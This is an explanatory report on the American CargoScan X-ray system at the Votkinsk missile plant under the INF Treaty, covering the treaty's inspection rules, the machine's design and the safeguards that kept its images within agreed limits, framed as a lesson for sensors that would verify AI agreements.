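# The CargoScan X-ray dispute at Votkinsk and the limits of AI monitoring sensors

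## What were American inspectors checking at Votkinsk, and why was it hard?

CargoScan was an X-ray system that the United States built to look at Soviet missiles inside the tubes and railcars that carried them. It stood outside the gate of the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, a missile factory in the Ural Mountains, where American inspectors kept a permanent watch from July 1988 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In March 1990 the Soviets sent three missiles out of the plant without the scan that the Americans demanded, partly because the machine might record more than both governments had agreed inspectors could learn. Sensors that check agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would have the same problem, since an instrument good enough to confirm one fact about a site usually picks up others as well.

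Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers, and never to possess such missiles again. They had 18 months to destroy the shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the rest. The Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles for destruction and the United States 846, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the official history of the American agency that carried out the inspections. Both countries finished destroying them in May 1991. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the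 Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

The SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could strike separate targets, had driven the negotiations. Its range of 5,000 kilometres covered Western Europe, the Middle East and most of Asia. NATO responded in 1979 with a plan to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering talks, and the treaty eventually removed both the SS-20s and the American missiles.

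American negotiators had asked for on-site inspection in arms control talks for more than 30 years and had seldom got it. The INF Treaty granted it on a large scale. Inspectors could count missiles at bases, watch their destruction, and come back at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. But the articles in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987) exclude missile production plants from those visits. The factories came under a separate arrangement.

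### Why Votkinsk, and why Magna

Inspectors could watch the destruction of the existing SS-20s from start to finish, but making sure that nobody built new ones was harder. Article VI of the treaty banned the production of intermediate-range missiles and of any of their stages, the rocket sections that burn in turn during flight. The Soviet Union planned to keep building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile whose range put it outside the treaty, and the first stage of the SS-25 looked like the first stage of the SS-20.

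The negotiators dealt with this by writing an exception. Each side could build a permitted missile with a stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned one, as long as it built no other look-alike stage. In return, Article XI gave the other side the right to continuously monitor the exits of any plant that did final assembly of a missile with such a stage, beginning 30 days after the treaty came into force and lasting for up to 13 years. The treaty named Votkinsk as the Soviet plant.

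This kind of inspection is called portal monitoring. Inspectors keep a permanent watch on a site's exits and perimeter without entering the site. In the treaty, the state whose inspectors do the checking is the inspecting Party, and the state whose site they check is the inspected Party. At Votkinsk, the inspecting Party could keep up to 30 people at the gate at any one time but could not enter the plant.

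Votkinsk was then a closed city of 100,000 people, and its plant had assembled three of the missile types that the treaty banned, including the SS-20. Colonel Douglas Englund of the US Army led in the first team of 24 inspectors on 2 July 1988. Their compound covered about two and a half acres, some 50 yards in front of the plant's main exit and beside its rail line and road. They worked in pairs, in shifts round the clock, and patrolled a perimeter of 4.7 kilometres. Employees of a contractor, the Hughes Technical Services Company, soon filled up to 23 of the 30 places, with a few officers and officials in charge. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who worked there from 1991, told Harahan that inspectors had to request permission to leave the compound 24 hours ahead and were often refused.

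The United States had no plant that matched the description in Article XI, since it assembled no permitted missile with a look-alike stage. In that case, the treaty let the Soviet Union monitor a former production plant that both sides agreed on. They chose Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. A Soviet team about the same size as the American one reached Utah on the day that Englund's team reached Votkinsk. It monitored a fenced area of 185 acres, which 400 to 500 vehicles left each week.

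The Soviet inspectors at Magna had a simpler job. Any cargo at least as large as the first stage of a Pershing II, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across, had to pass through their inspection area. In December 1989 the two governments signed the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (text from the Federation of American Scientists), which fixed the equipment and procedures for INF inspections. It lowered the length threshold at Magna to 3.25 metres and let the Soviet inspectors directly view and measure every missile or stage above that size. The same clause kept imaging machines out of Magna, though either side could cancel the arrangement.

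Harahan writes that reciprocity complicated portal monitoring more than any other type of INF inspection, because whatever one side did at Votkinsk influenced what the other did at Magna, Utah. When the Americans asked for a more intrusive check at Votkinsk, they were also, in effect, offering to accept one at Magna.

### Two missiles in similar tubes

Each missile left Votkinsk in a special railcar, sealed inside a launch canister, the tube used to transport and fire it. From the outside, an SS-25 on its way to a legitimate base looked much like an SS-20, because the two missiles' canisters and railcars were similar in size and weight. American officials worried that the Soviet Union might keep making SS-20s in secret by putting them in SS-25 canisters and declaring them as SS-25s.

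The SS-20 and SS-25 differed beyond the first stage. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the listed length of the second stage was 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25. Inspectors had to check the second stage because an exception in Article VI allowed a first stage that looked like the SS-20's. A missile whose second stage also matched the SS-20's was a violation.

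The inspectors had to distinguish two stage lengths that differed by 20 centimetres, or about 7 percent, while the stage was in a closed canister inside a railcar. The Memorandum of Agreement accepted measurements of treaty items that came within 3 percent of the declared figure. For the 2.87-metre SS-20 stage, that is nearly 9 centimetres. If the same tolerance applied to both stages, the longest acceptable SS-20 stage would measure about 2.96 metres and the shortest acceptable SS-25 stage about 2.98, a difference of 2 centimetres. A measurement through the canister wall could tell the stages apart, but it had to be accurate.

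Besides the precision it required, the inspection was difficult because the missile on the railcar was, in every lawful case, an SS-25, one of the most modern missiles the Soviet Union had. The treaty did not entitle the United States to study it. The parties had agreed that inspectors could learn only whether a given missile was an SS-20 or had more than one stage like those of an SS-20. This was the agreed information. Anything else that an instrument recorded about the SS-25, or let its owner infer, was excess information. Opening every canister and having an engineer measure the missile would have settled the treaty question at once, but it would also have given the Americans a regular close look at a weapon aimed at them.

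### From the plant to the railway

The treaty left much of the gate routine to be settled later. Article XIII set up a Special Verification Commission, a US-Soviet body that met at either side's request to resolve compliance questions and agree on measures to make the treaty work better. It began meeting in Geneva in June 1988. Problems at the two gates went to the governments and from there to the commission, and Harahan counts portal monitoring among its main topics for the first 18 months. The commission produced a statement on procedures at Votkinsk in December 1988 and the much longer Memorandum of Agreement a year later.

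Inspectors needed each large cargo to pass through one place before they could measure it. The treaty's Protocol on Inspections required the Soviet side to maintain a perimeter around the plant and designate one portal with at most one rail line and one road, within 50 metres of each other. Every vehicle that could hold an SS-20 had to leave through this portal. The protocol allowed up to two further exits, but Votkinsk had none. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency. Inspectors also patrolled the perimeter, but they could check only that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved objects over or through it.

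At the portal itself the procedure ran as follows.

1. The Soviet side declared any large shipment to the inspectors before it reached the portal.
2. The declaration stated whether the shipment contained a missile, or a missile stage, at least as large and heavy as the treaty item.
3. The inspectors measured the vehicle. A railcar shorter than 14.00 metres went on its way, as did a lorry whose cargo section was shorter than that.
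4. The Soviet side opened any longer vehicle so that the inspectors could look in. If the declaration was "no missile" and they saw no container or shrouded object big enough to hold one, the check ended there. If they did see one, it fell to the Soviet side to demonstrate that it held no SS-20.
5. If the declaration was "missile", the inspectors measured the launch canister from the outside while a Soviet escort watched and certified the figures. They could put no measuring equipment inside it.
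6. They then had the right to image the contents of the canister, which was the purpose of CargoScan, and on a limited number of occasions to have the canister opened.

The inspectors entered their measurements on agreed forms, and a report in English and Russian followed each month.

The 14.00-metre figure comes from a minute the two sides signed in Geneva in May 1988, which the U.S. Department of State prints with the treaty. It is the agreed length of an SS-20 without its front section, which carries the warheads. The United States agreed not to inspect anything smaller than an SS-20 launch canister, which is longer than the bare missile. A missile without its canister could therefore have left uninspected, so the Soviet side gave an assurance that no shipment between the two sizes would leave.

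The 14-metre threshold had a weak point. Article VI banned single stages as well as whole missiles, but subtracting the second stage leaves a first stage only about 11 metres long. The treaty's counting rules explain the choice of threshold, since they treat the canister or the assembled missile as the unit when the owner does not store or move the missile in separate stages. Read literally, the gate rules would have let an SS-20 leave in pieces without inspection. The gate therefore gave little assurance about parts, although cheating this way would have been much more awkward because the Soviet Union would have needed a second, secret assembly plant.

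Inspectors did not weigh the vehicles, although the treaty had provided for it. Under the protocol, a vehicle was subject to further inspection only if it was both large enough and heavy enough to hold the banned missile, and the inspecting Party could install scales. An American delegation watched a test of rail scales in the plant's holding yard in the spring of 1988, but the United States then decided not to install any at Votkinsk. Under the Memorandum of Agreement, nobody would weigh the vehicles, and in exchange the Soviet side would open every one that was 14.00 metres or longer. Either side could end this arrangement on six months' notice and return to the weight criterion once both had agreed on the sensors.

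The trade made sense for the Americans. The scale's purpose was to excuse light vehicles from inspection, and looking through an open door did that more directly, with no instrument to calibrate or reading to dispute. A scale also couldn't have helped inspectors tell the two missiles apart, because their canisters weighed about the same. The Soviets gave up some privacy about what else left in long railcars, but they avoided having a foreign scale record the weight of each permitted missile.

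### Eight openings a year

The canisters of the SS-20 and SS-25 were so alike that outside measurements could not tell the missiles apart. The treaty therefore let the inspectors look inside a canister up to eight times a year, and they chose which missile to check. With Soviet escorts present, the front end of the canister was removed while the missile stayed inside. This was later done in a building with controlled temperature and humidity that the Soviet side paid for. The inspectors measured the length and diameter of the missile's stages by an agreed method, to make sure that it was not an SS-20 and had no more than one stage like those of an SS-20.

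Harahan calls this right a deterrent, and its strength depends on the chance of catching a disguised missile. If a fraction *f* of a large output were disguised SS-20s and the inspectors picked at random, eight openings would find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)⁸. That is about 57 percent if one missile in ten is disguised and about 34 percent if one in twenty is. Over three years, 24 openings would raise these chances to about 92 and 71 percent.

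| Share of output that is disguised SS-20s | Chance of detection in one year (8 openings) | Chance of detection in three years (24 openings) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | more than 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 71% |
| 1% | 8% | 21% |

The openings protected much better against a programme of violations than against a single smuggled missile. The data that the two sides exchanged with the treaty list many SS-20 bases with nine missiles each. Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that a plant ships 90 missiles a year. To equip one such base in a year, it would have to disguise nine of them, or one in ten, and the risk of discovery would be 59 percent. (This is slightly higher than the formula gives, because the inspectors never open the same missile twice.) A government that cared about the treaty would think hard before accepting that risk for nine missiles. If it smuggled out only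 one SS-20, the risk would be eight in 90, or 9 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the openings were spread at random over the plant's whole output. A careful cheat could exploit this, because both sides knew how many openings were left. The Memorandum of Agreement defined the year as twelve months from the treaty's entry into force, so each year's allowance expired at the end of May. If the inspectors had used their eighth opening in January, the plant could have shipped disguised missiles until June without fear of another. The inspectors' best answer was to hold at least one opening back until late in the year, which left fewer to use before then. An opening in reserve still had some effect, because the plant could never be sure that the next canister would stay shut.

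A disguised missile was harder to catch once it had left the Votkinsk gate. At missile bases, the protocol let American inspectors look at the outside of a canister that the Soviet side declared to hold a permitted missile, measure it and use radiation detectors, but they could not ask for it to be opened. Votkinsk was the only place where the treaty let them see the stages of an SS-25.

### What a scan of every missile added

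The Americans' right to image canisters had no annual limit, so they could scan every missile that left Votkinsk. Their chance of catching one disguised SS-20 would then depend on how reliably the scan showed the length of the second stage, rather than mainly on whether they happened to pick that missile for a random opening. If the scan got the answer right nine times out of ten, the chance of catching the single smuggled missile in the example above would rise from 9 percent to 90 percent. Inspectors would also detect it while the railcar was still at the gate.

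A scanner that missed half of all disguised missiles would still have a 99.8 percent chance of catching at least one of nine, provided its misses were independent of one another. But a disguise that got past the scanner once would probably get past it every time, so opening canisters remained useful after the scanner arrived. An inspector looking inside could find a disguise designed to defeat the X-ray, and the Soviet side could not know which canister would be opened.

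The Americans worked without the scanner for the first 20 months. In June 1989 Soviet officials still had to approve its technical documents, and Soviet engineers had not finished its building, according to the Federation of American Scientists web edition of the official history. Until the spring of 1990 the inspectors had tape measures, perimeter patrols and at most sixteen openings over two treaty years. By the same formula, sixteen openings give an 81 percent chance of catching a scheme that disguised one missile in ten, and a 56 percent chance for one in twenty. Washington did not regard its monitoring as fully operational until inspectors could scan.

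The Soviet side had reason to prefer the openings to a scanner. Eight openings a year briefly exposed eight lawful missiles to escorted inspectors with measuring tools. A scanner used on every railcar would produce an image of every SS-25 the plant shipped, on American-owned equipment.

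## How did CargoScan make an image, and how much could it have shown?

CargoScan worked much like an airport baggage scanner, but was large enough for a railcar. An X-ray source stood on one side of a short rail spur and a column of detectors on the other. A cable drew the railcar slowly between them, and a computer turned the detector readings into a picture of its contents. The idea of imaging came from Soviet negotiators in Geneva, who proposed that American inspectors at Votkinsk could use approved sensors and imaging devices, according to FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

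The two governments described CargoScan in the fifth annex of the Memorandum of Agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists has published. The annex lists the whole system under Bechtel National, an engineering and construction company. American Science and Engineering made the imaging system, and Varian Associates made the X-ray source, a particle accelerator called the Linatron 3000.

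### From electrons to a picture

The Linatron used microwaves to speed electrons down a tube into a metal target. As the target stopped them, the electrons gave off X-rays at every energy up to their own, which for CargoScan was at most 9 million electronvolts (MeV), dozens of times the energy of a hospital X-ray. Most of the photons, the individual packets of X-ray energy, were far weaker. In the agreed spectrum, about three-fifths of them are below 0.9 MeV and fewer than one in 25 is above 4 MeV.

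A slit narrowed the X-rays to a vertical fan, tall but only about a centimetre thick where it met the railcar. The source fired in pulses of 4.2 microseconds. The railcar moved less than a thousandth of a millimetre during a pulse, so its motion did not blur the picture. On the far side, each detector recorded how much radiation got through at its height. Three pulses produced one column of the picture, and because the railcar kept moving forward, the next three produced the next column.

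CargoScan produced a shadow picture. Symmetry's *High-energy X-rays search containers* (2010), which describes the scanners used at ports, explains that X-rays show the basic shapes of objects in a container and that fewer X-rays get through denser objects. Everything along a ray's path adds to the same shadow, so the railcar wall, the canister, the missile's casing and its fuel all overlapped in the image.

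CargoScan built its picture column by column, which suited a machine meant for measuring length. The X-ray fan always crossed the track at right angles, so an object's length in the picture depended only on how far the railcar had moved, not on how close the missile lay to the source. A single flash from one point would have enlarged the parts nearer the source, and inspectors would have had to correct for that.

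After the inspectors measured the canister, the Soviet side closed the railcar and moved it to the transport system. The inspectors then attached the railcar to the cable and controlled its movement. They turned the beam on when one marker on the outside of the railcar reached the machine, and off when a second marker did. The picture appeared on a video screen.

The annex gives two sets of figures because the machine could run on 50-hertz or 60-hertz power. Soviet mains power ran at 50 hertz, so the table shows the values for that frequency.

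| Characteristic | Agreed value at 50 hertz |
|---|---|
| Highest photon energy | 9 MeV |
| Pulses | 50 per second |
| Dose rate 1 metre from the source | no more than 670 rads per minute |
| Distance from the source to the near wall of the railcar | at least 3.0 metres |
| Vertical angle of the beam | 28.5 degrees |
| Beam width at the near wall | up to 1.0 cm at full intensity, up to 1.6 cm at half |
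| Railcar speed | 15 cm per second, plus or minus 20 percent |
| Pulses per pixel | 3 |
| Width of one pixel along the railcar | 7.2 mm |

### Telling 20 centimetres apart

The inspectors needed to tell from the image whether a second stage was 2.87 or 3.07 metres long. At 7.2 millimetres per pixel, the 20-centimetre difference spans about 28 pixels.

The 7.2-millimetre pixel size does not quite agree with the other figures. At 15 centimetres per second and 50 pulses per second, the railcar moved 3 millimetres between pulses, or 9 millimetres in three pulses, and the 60-hertz figures give the same result. It moved 7.2 millimetres in three pulses only at the slowest permitted speed, 12 centimetres per second. Perhaps the designers quoted the machine's best case. At 9 millimetres per pixel, the 20 centimetres span 22 pixels, and at the fastest permitted speed they still span 18. If an inspector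 misplaced each end of the stage by one 9-millimetre pixel, the measured length would be wrong by less than 2 centimetres. By this arithmetic, the machine's resolution was much finer than it needed to be.

Uncertainty about the railcar's speed used up some of the margin. The picture recorded time, and the computer needed the railcar's speed to convert time into length. If the railcar ran 7 percent slower than the speed used in the calculation, an SS-20 stage would look as long as an SS-25 stage. The annex's 20 percent allowance on speed was therefore far too loose for measuring length. The system must have tracked the railcar's actual position, held its speed much steadier than the annex required, or used an object of known length in the picture as a scale.

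The other was the shape of the stage, which has domed ends. Suppose the dome is half a sphere with a radius of 70 centimetres. Over the first 10 centimetres beyond the end of the straight section, its outline drops by only 7 millimetres, or one pixel. An inspector could easily misjudge where the straight section ended by several centimetres. That is probably why the memorandum required the image to show points further round the curve, where the outline turns away more sharply. It is also a fair reason to want pixels much smaller than a 20-centimetre difference seems to need.

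The annex gave CargoScan a nominal resolution of 7.2 millimetres. It required any imaging machine that the Soviet side might later bring to Magna to have a resolution "not better than 10.0 millimeters". This limited the detail Soviet inspectors could see, and the characteristics listed for CargoScan included no equivalent limit.

### What an unrestricted scan could have shown

The rules confined the picture to strips along the top and bottom edges of the second stage, but the fan-shaped beam was tall enough to cover the stage's full thickness. The middle of a railcar 3.1 metres wide would be about 4.5 metres from the source, and at that distance a 28.5-degree fan is about 2.3 metres tall. The memorandum placed points on the second stage's casing 69.5 centimetres either side of the centre line, so the stage was at least 1.39 metres thick.

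The operators could have recorded the whole missile by leaving the beam on. At 15 centimetres per second, the second stage of an SS-25 took about 20 seconds to pass the beam, and a missile 14 metres long would have taken a little over a minute and a half.

The middle of a stage is harder to X-ray because solid propellant is thick and fairly dense, and a photon's chance of getting through falls exponentially with the thickness of the material. At a typical propellant density of 1.8 grams per cubic centimetre, a 9 MeV photon travels about 23 centimetres on average before interacting, and a 1 MeV photon only about 8. Through 1.39 metres of solid propellant, roughly one in 400 of the 9 MeV photons would arrive undisturbed, compared with fewer than one in ten million at 1 MeV. A hollow channel down the middle of the fuel would let more through. These rough figures suggest that CargoScan could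 have formed an image through the thickest part of the missile, probably a grainy one, using the small share of its photons at the top of the energy range. A ray through the top or bottom edge of a cylinder crosses much less material, so the permitted strips were also the easiest part to image.

An unrestricted image would have had intelligence value. In most solid-fuel rockets, a channel runs through the propellant, which burns outward from the channel's surface. The channel's shape determines how much surface is burning at each moment, and so how thrust changes during flight. A side view would have shown much of that shape, along with the domes of the casing, the nozzles, the joints between the stages and the dense parts of the guidance equipment. An analyst could have measured the volume of propellant in all three stages, calculated its weight and estimated how far the missile could carry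 a given payload. The casing hid all of this from an inspector standing at the end of an opened canister.

Since the Americans could scan every missile, they would also have had a series of pictures to compare. A change in the propellant or in a joint would have shown up as a difference between one month's missiles and the next.

A shadow picture shows how much material lies along each X-ray's path but little about its chemistry, so CargoScan would not have revealed the propellant's recipe. It would usually have missed cracks, bonding faults and other features much smaller than a pixel. It could not have shown the warhead either, because the missiles left Votkinsk without one. Lifflander (2015), in a first-person account of the site, describes an SS-25 leaving the gate on its way to be armed.

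The later history of the technology is some evidence that it could show more than the length of a stage. *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995) calls the X-ray system at the port of Tacoma, Washington, a "direct descendant" of the one at Votkinsk. A company that had helped the US Air Force to develop and test the Votkinsk system at Sandia National Laboratory had adapted the technology for law enforcement, first at Houston. In three months of trials at Tacoma, operators scanned 2,676 cargoes. They were inspecting cargo in general, and no treaty restricted the image. CargoScan's source was also strong by later standards, since Symmetry gives 6 MeV as the upper end for accelerator scanners at ports 20 years afterwards.

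### Could the X-rays have harmed the missile?

According to Lifflander, the Soviet side worried that the machine would reveal design details and that the X-rays would affect the solid fuel. He gives no figures for the second worry, but the memorandum's numbers allow an estimate.

The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, equal to a hundredth of a joule per kilogram. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so 670 rads a minute at 1 metre becomes about 74 rads a minute at 3 metres, or 1.2 rads a second. With the railcar moving at 15 centimetres a second, a beam 1.0 to 1.6 centimetres wide takes 0.07 to 0.11 seconds to pass a given point. One scan would therefore give a point on the railcar's near wall roughly a tenth of a rad, about what a person absorbs from natural background radiation in five months. The fuel would have received less, since it was further from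 the source and behind the walls of the railcar and canister.

A dose that small would have warmed the propellant by about a millionth of a degree, too little to set it off.

Slow chemical damage is the more reasonable concern. Radiation breaks chemical bonds, and the rubbery binder in solid propellant has to stay sound for years. But it normally takes much higher doses than CargoScan's to damage rubbers and plastics. Manufacturers routinely sterilise plastic and rubber medical parts with about 2.5 million rads, some 25 million times the dose from one CargoScan pass. Even a hundred repeated scans would have delivered only about 10 rads.

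This comparison does not prove the scans were safe, because the SS-25's propellant was not medical plastic and some compounds are more sensitive than others. Only tests on the actual fuel could have settled the matter, and only the Soviet side had the fuel. If the railcar had accidentally stopped with the beam on, the strip of wall facing the source would have absorbed about 74 rads every minute, which is hundreds of times more than a normal scan but still tiny beside a sterilising dose. The machine had a shutter that could block the beam, and the annex set a maximum dose rate and a minimum distance from the source. These numbers make it unlikely that routine scans harmed the missiles. The worry that scans would reveal design details was much better founded.

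### Nineteen months to build

In April 1988, before the treaty came into force, a Soviet delegation went to Albuquerque, New Mexico, to examine a full-scale model of the proposed scanning equipment, as Harahan recounts. The treaty required the Soviet Union to make sure that the Americans could set up a permanent monitoring system within six months after the treaty took effect, by December 1988.

Most of the system was working by the following June. The inspectors had traffic lights, closed-circuit television, gates and infrared sensors that measured passing vehicles. Lifflander recalls that only CargoScan ran behind schedule.

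Much of the work had to happen in sequence and needed both governments, so either side could delay it at several points without refusing anything. During the first treaty year, Soviet engineers laid the building's foundation, put in the rail spur and erected a wall to shield people from the radiation. In June 1989 the Americans still had to ship the equipment and test that it worked safely, and Soviet officials then had to approve both the machine and the procedures for using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists edition of the history. Every item for the site had to be listed on official documents, pass inspection in Moscow and then travel another 1,000 kilometres to a closed city.

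Work sped up in the second half of 1989, and all the modules were in place by mid-November. Technicians installed the Linatron, the X-ray source, in January 1990, 19 months after the treaty came into force. The two governments had signed the Memorandum of Agreement on 21 December, which also addressed the missed deadline by stating that the six-month obligation did not prevent either side from installing agreed equipment later.

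The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) gives a slightly different account, reporting "considerable delay" in building and testing the machine and putting its installation in February. It also dates the signing of the memorandum at least nine months too early, so Harahan's dates are safer to use.

CargoScan's cost is unclear. GAO's *Arms Control* (1991), a report by the American congressional audit office, found the costs of carrying out the treaty hard to identify, because agencies did not always account for them separately and left out the salaries of full-time military staff. Harahan gives $1.8 million for the June 1988 contract with Hughes to operate and maintain the gate, and early estimates put the inspection agency's whole annual budget at more than $120 million, but neither figure gives the scanner's cost separately.

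American experts tested the finished machine and declared it ready to image missiles. It still needed Soviet approval under the sequence both sides had followed until then.

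## What rules kept the equipment to the agreed information?

The Soviet side could judge the finished machine against a written standard. In the Federation of American Scientists text of the Memorandum of Agreement, the annex that listed CargoScan's parts also set out which part of a missile the machine could show, how operators would limit the scan to that part, and what would happen to the images. Other clauses covered every piece of equipment that either country brought in for inspections.

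### The permitted image

The permitted image was 339 centimetres long. It covered the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the SS-25's second stage, plus 25 centimetres at the end where the scan began and 7 centimetres at the other. Along that length it showed only two strips, one from the top of the launch canister down to 69.5 centimetres above the missile's centre line, and the other from 69.5 centimetres below the centre line down to the bottom of the canister.

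The 307-centimetre length excludes the domes at the ends of the casing. The 2.87 metres for the SS-20's second stage presumably excludes its domes too, since the treaty's data tables, in the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987), list that stage as 4.60 metres from end to end. The 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles was therefore in the length of the straight parts of their casings.

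The memorandum gives no diameter for the SS-25's canister, so the heights below are based on the SS-20's canister, which was similar in size. The treaty's tables list its diameter as 2.14 metres.

| Height relative to the missile's centre line | What lay there | In the image? |
|---|---|---|
| 69.5 to 107 cm above | Canister wall, gap, top edge of the casing | Yes |
| 69.5 cm below to 69.5 cm above | Nearly all of the casing, the fuel and its central channel, the nozzle | No |
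| 69.5 to 107 cm below | Bottom edge of the casing, gap, canister wall | Yes |

The excluded band was 139 centimetres tall, about two-thirds of the canister's height. The two strips together covered about 2.5 square metres, or 6 percent of the side view of a canister 19.32 metres long. Much of that area showed no missile. An SS-20's second stage is at most 1.47 metres across, so its casing would extend only 4 centimetres above the upper line and 4 centimetres below the lower one.

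The strips kept the most sensitive part of the motor, the channel in the fuel, out of the X-ray image. A ray just above the upper line would cross at most 48 centimetres of an SS-20's second stage, all of it close to the outer wall.

The strips were still enough to measure the stage, because its length can be measured along its edge. Seen from the side, the top of the casing is a straight line that curves downward at each end, where the domes begin. Each curve crosses the 69.5-centimetre line and leaves the strip. The bottom edge mirrors the top, making four crossing points, and the Soviet side had to ensure that all four appeared in the image.

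The distance between the two crossing points on one edge is the length of the straight part plus a small addition at each end. That addition depends only on the casing's diameter and the shape of its domes. If two stages have the same domes and diameter but differ in length by 20 centimetres, the distances between their crossing points also differ by 20 centimetres. Inspectors could have worked out the addition for a genuine SS-25 by scanning a missile whose canister they had also opened and measured.

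One pair of points gave a length, and the other pair checked it. If the missile sat a centimetre too high in the railcar, the crossing points along the top would move slightly apart and those along the bottom slightly closer together. Averaging the two lengths would cancel most of the error. The annex also kept the four points away from the extreme edges of the picture, where quality might be poor.

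A hidden SS-20 would have shown up in one of two ways. If its second stage started at the same place as an SS-25's, the far end would fall 20 centimetres short, well inside the frame. If the stage lay somewhere else in the canister, one or both ends might be missing from the frame. In that case, the annex required the inspectors to move the railcar back and scan it again, and a second failure to show both ends would be hard to explain.

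The strips contained some excess information. They showed the thickness of the canister wall, the fittings that held the missile in place, and the curve of the domes, and may also have shown the thickness of the casing. The negotiators evidently accepted this to get a usable measurement. Part of it revealed nothing new, since inspectors could already measure the stages' diameter when they opened a canister.

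### Keeping the scan inside the frame

The operators could have recorded more than the two strips, on purpose or by mistake, by leaving the beam on too long, recording the middle band, running the machine at an unannounced time or using a stronger beam. The annex had at least one safeguard against each.

The markers on the railcar guarded against a scan that ran into the first or third stage. The Soviet side attached them before each scan, so it decided where the picture of its own missile began and ended. To protect the Americans against misplaced markers, the rules required all four crossing points to appear in the picture.

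The markers could not keep the middle band out of the picture, because the fan of X-rays was tall enough to cover the whole missile. Excluding the band depended on the column of detectors on the far side of the track. The Soviet side supplied the figures for setting the column's height, the inspectors adjusted it while Soviet staff watched, and the Soviet side then confirmed the setting. The annex does not explain how one column recorded two separate strips. The column may have had a gap in the middle, which an observer could have seen. If instead the operators switched off the middle detectors or discarded their readings, nobody could have checked the exclusion by looking, because it would have depended on electronics and software.

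The Soviet side could also put up a shield to keep X-rays off the excluded parts of the missile. A shield has a large advantage over a detector setting because it blocks the X-rays themselves, however the machine is programmed. It would also have protected most of the stage's fuel from exposure, which addressed the other Soviet worry. Inspectors had to accept that an oversized shield might hide the ends of the stage, but the four points protected them here too.

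A further check used small radiation detectors on the outside of the railcar, separate from the ones that made the picture, to show afterwards where the beam had fallen. The two sides had not chosen the type of detector when they signed the memorandum. One candidate was the thermoluminescent detector, a crystal that stores energy from radiation and releases it as light when heated. The other was the ionisation chamber, which measures the electric charge that radiation frees in a gas. The sides had three months after CargoScan's installation to test them, and could use both if they could not agree on one. Counted from the arrival of the X-ray source in January 1990, that period ran until about April.

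The procedure for these detectors gave neither side a chance to tamper with them alone:

1. Both sides controlled the tamper-resistant container that held the detectors between scans.
2. Before a scan, they set every detector to zero, and an inspector and a Soviet escort both confirmed it.
3. They picked two detectors at random, exposed them to a known dose and read them together, to check that the readings were right.
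4. The Soviet side placed the detectors on the side of the railcar nearest the X-ray source, some inside the permitted zone and some outside it. Others went where they would register only background radiation. The sides recorded each detector's number and position.
5. After the scan, the Soviet side took them down and both sides read them.

The two sides would read the crystals together but take turns reading the ionisation chambers, with the Soviet side going first. This is probably because heating a crystal uses up its signal, so it gives only one reading, while a chamber can usually be read more than once.

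By the earlier estimate, a single pass gave the railcar wall roughly a tenth of a rad, so detectors inside and outside the zone should have given clearly different readings. But the railcar detectors could show only where X-rays had fallen, not whether the machine had recorded them. Unless the Soviet side used its shield, X-rays fell on the middle band in every lawful scan, so the detectors were much better for checking the length of the scan than its height.

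The remaining safeguards covered the beam. The inspectors had to tell the Soviet side before switching the machine on, even for a test, so that they could not pass off an extra scan as a calibration run. The Soviet side could also use its own instruments to measure the beam's power and confirm when the beam went on and off, as long as this did not spoil the image. Measuring the power guarded against a beam stronger than the agreed one, which would have penetrated more fuel and produced a clearer picture of the interior.

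The X-ray beam's on and off times gave a simple check on how much of the railcar was scanned. At the agreed speed, 339 centimetres of railcar pass the beam in about 23 seconds, or 19 to 28 seconds if the speed varied by the permitted 20 percent. Scanning the whole missile would have taken about four times as long. A Soviet technician could have detected a scan that long with an X-ray counter and a stopwatch, without any knowledge of the American computer.

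### Erasing, storing and copying the pictures

If the image went beyond the permitted zone, the inspectors had to erase it from the machine's memory while the Soviet side watched, and then repeat the scan. They also had to explain the episode in the monthly inspection report. The report included the railcar detectors' readings only when those readings had led to a repeat scan.

Erasure was a weaker safeguard than those on the beam. An observer could watch an operator delete a file but could not see whether a copy remained elsewhere. The equipment list for the inspectors' data centre included several hard disks, floppy disk drives and magnetic tape drives, and the annex contained no test to confirm that data had been deleted. The image also appeared on a video screen, so inspectors could remember what they had seen after the file was deleted. The written explanation may have been a stronger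 safeguard than the deletion, since repeated accidental overruns in the monthly reports would soon have looked deliberate.

An image that stayed within the limits went into permanent storage at the portal. The inspectors also made two paper copies for the monthly report, and an inspector and a Soviet escort signed them. Each government kept a copy of the report, so the United States received a picture of every missile it scanned. The signatures kept either side from later using an altered picture to make or answer an accusation.

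The negotiators used the same idea for photographs. A Soviet escort took any photograph the inspectors requested, using the Americans' instant camera, and each side received a print. Inspectors could not take the photographs themselves, so they could not choose what else to include. The memorandum let the escort take test photographs first, and the Soviet side kept them.

Storing the images at the portal kept the original data in the Soviet Union, and a paper print usually holds less detail than the data behind it. But the portal buildings belonged to the American team. The treaty's annex on privileges gave the inspectors' offices the same protection as diplomatic premises, and their papers the same protection as a diplomat's. The team also had a fax machine and two dedicated telephone lines to the embassy in Moscow. The Soviet side could search inspectors' personal baggage on trips to the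 embassy, but not their papers. The storage rule made copying harder but did not prevent it.

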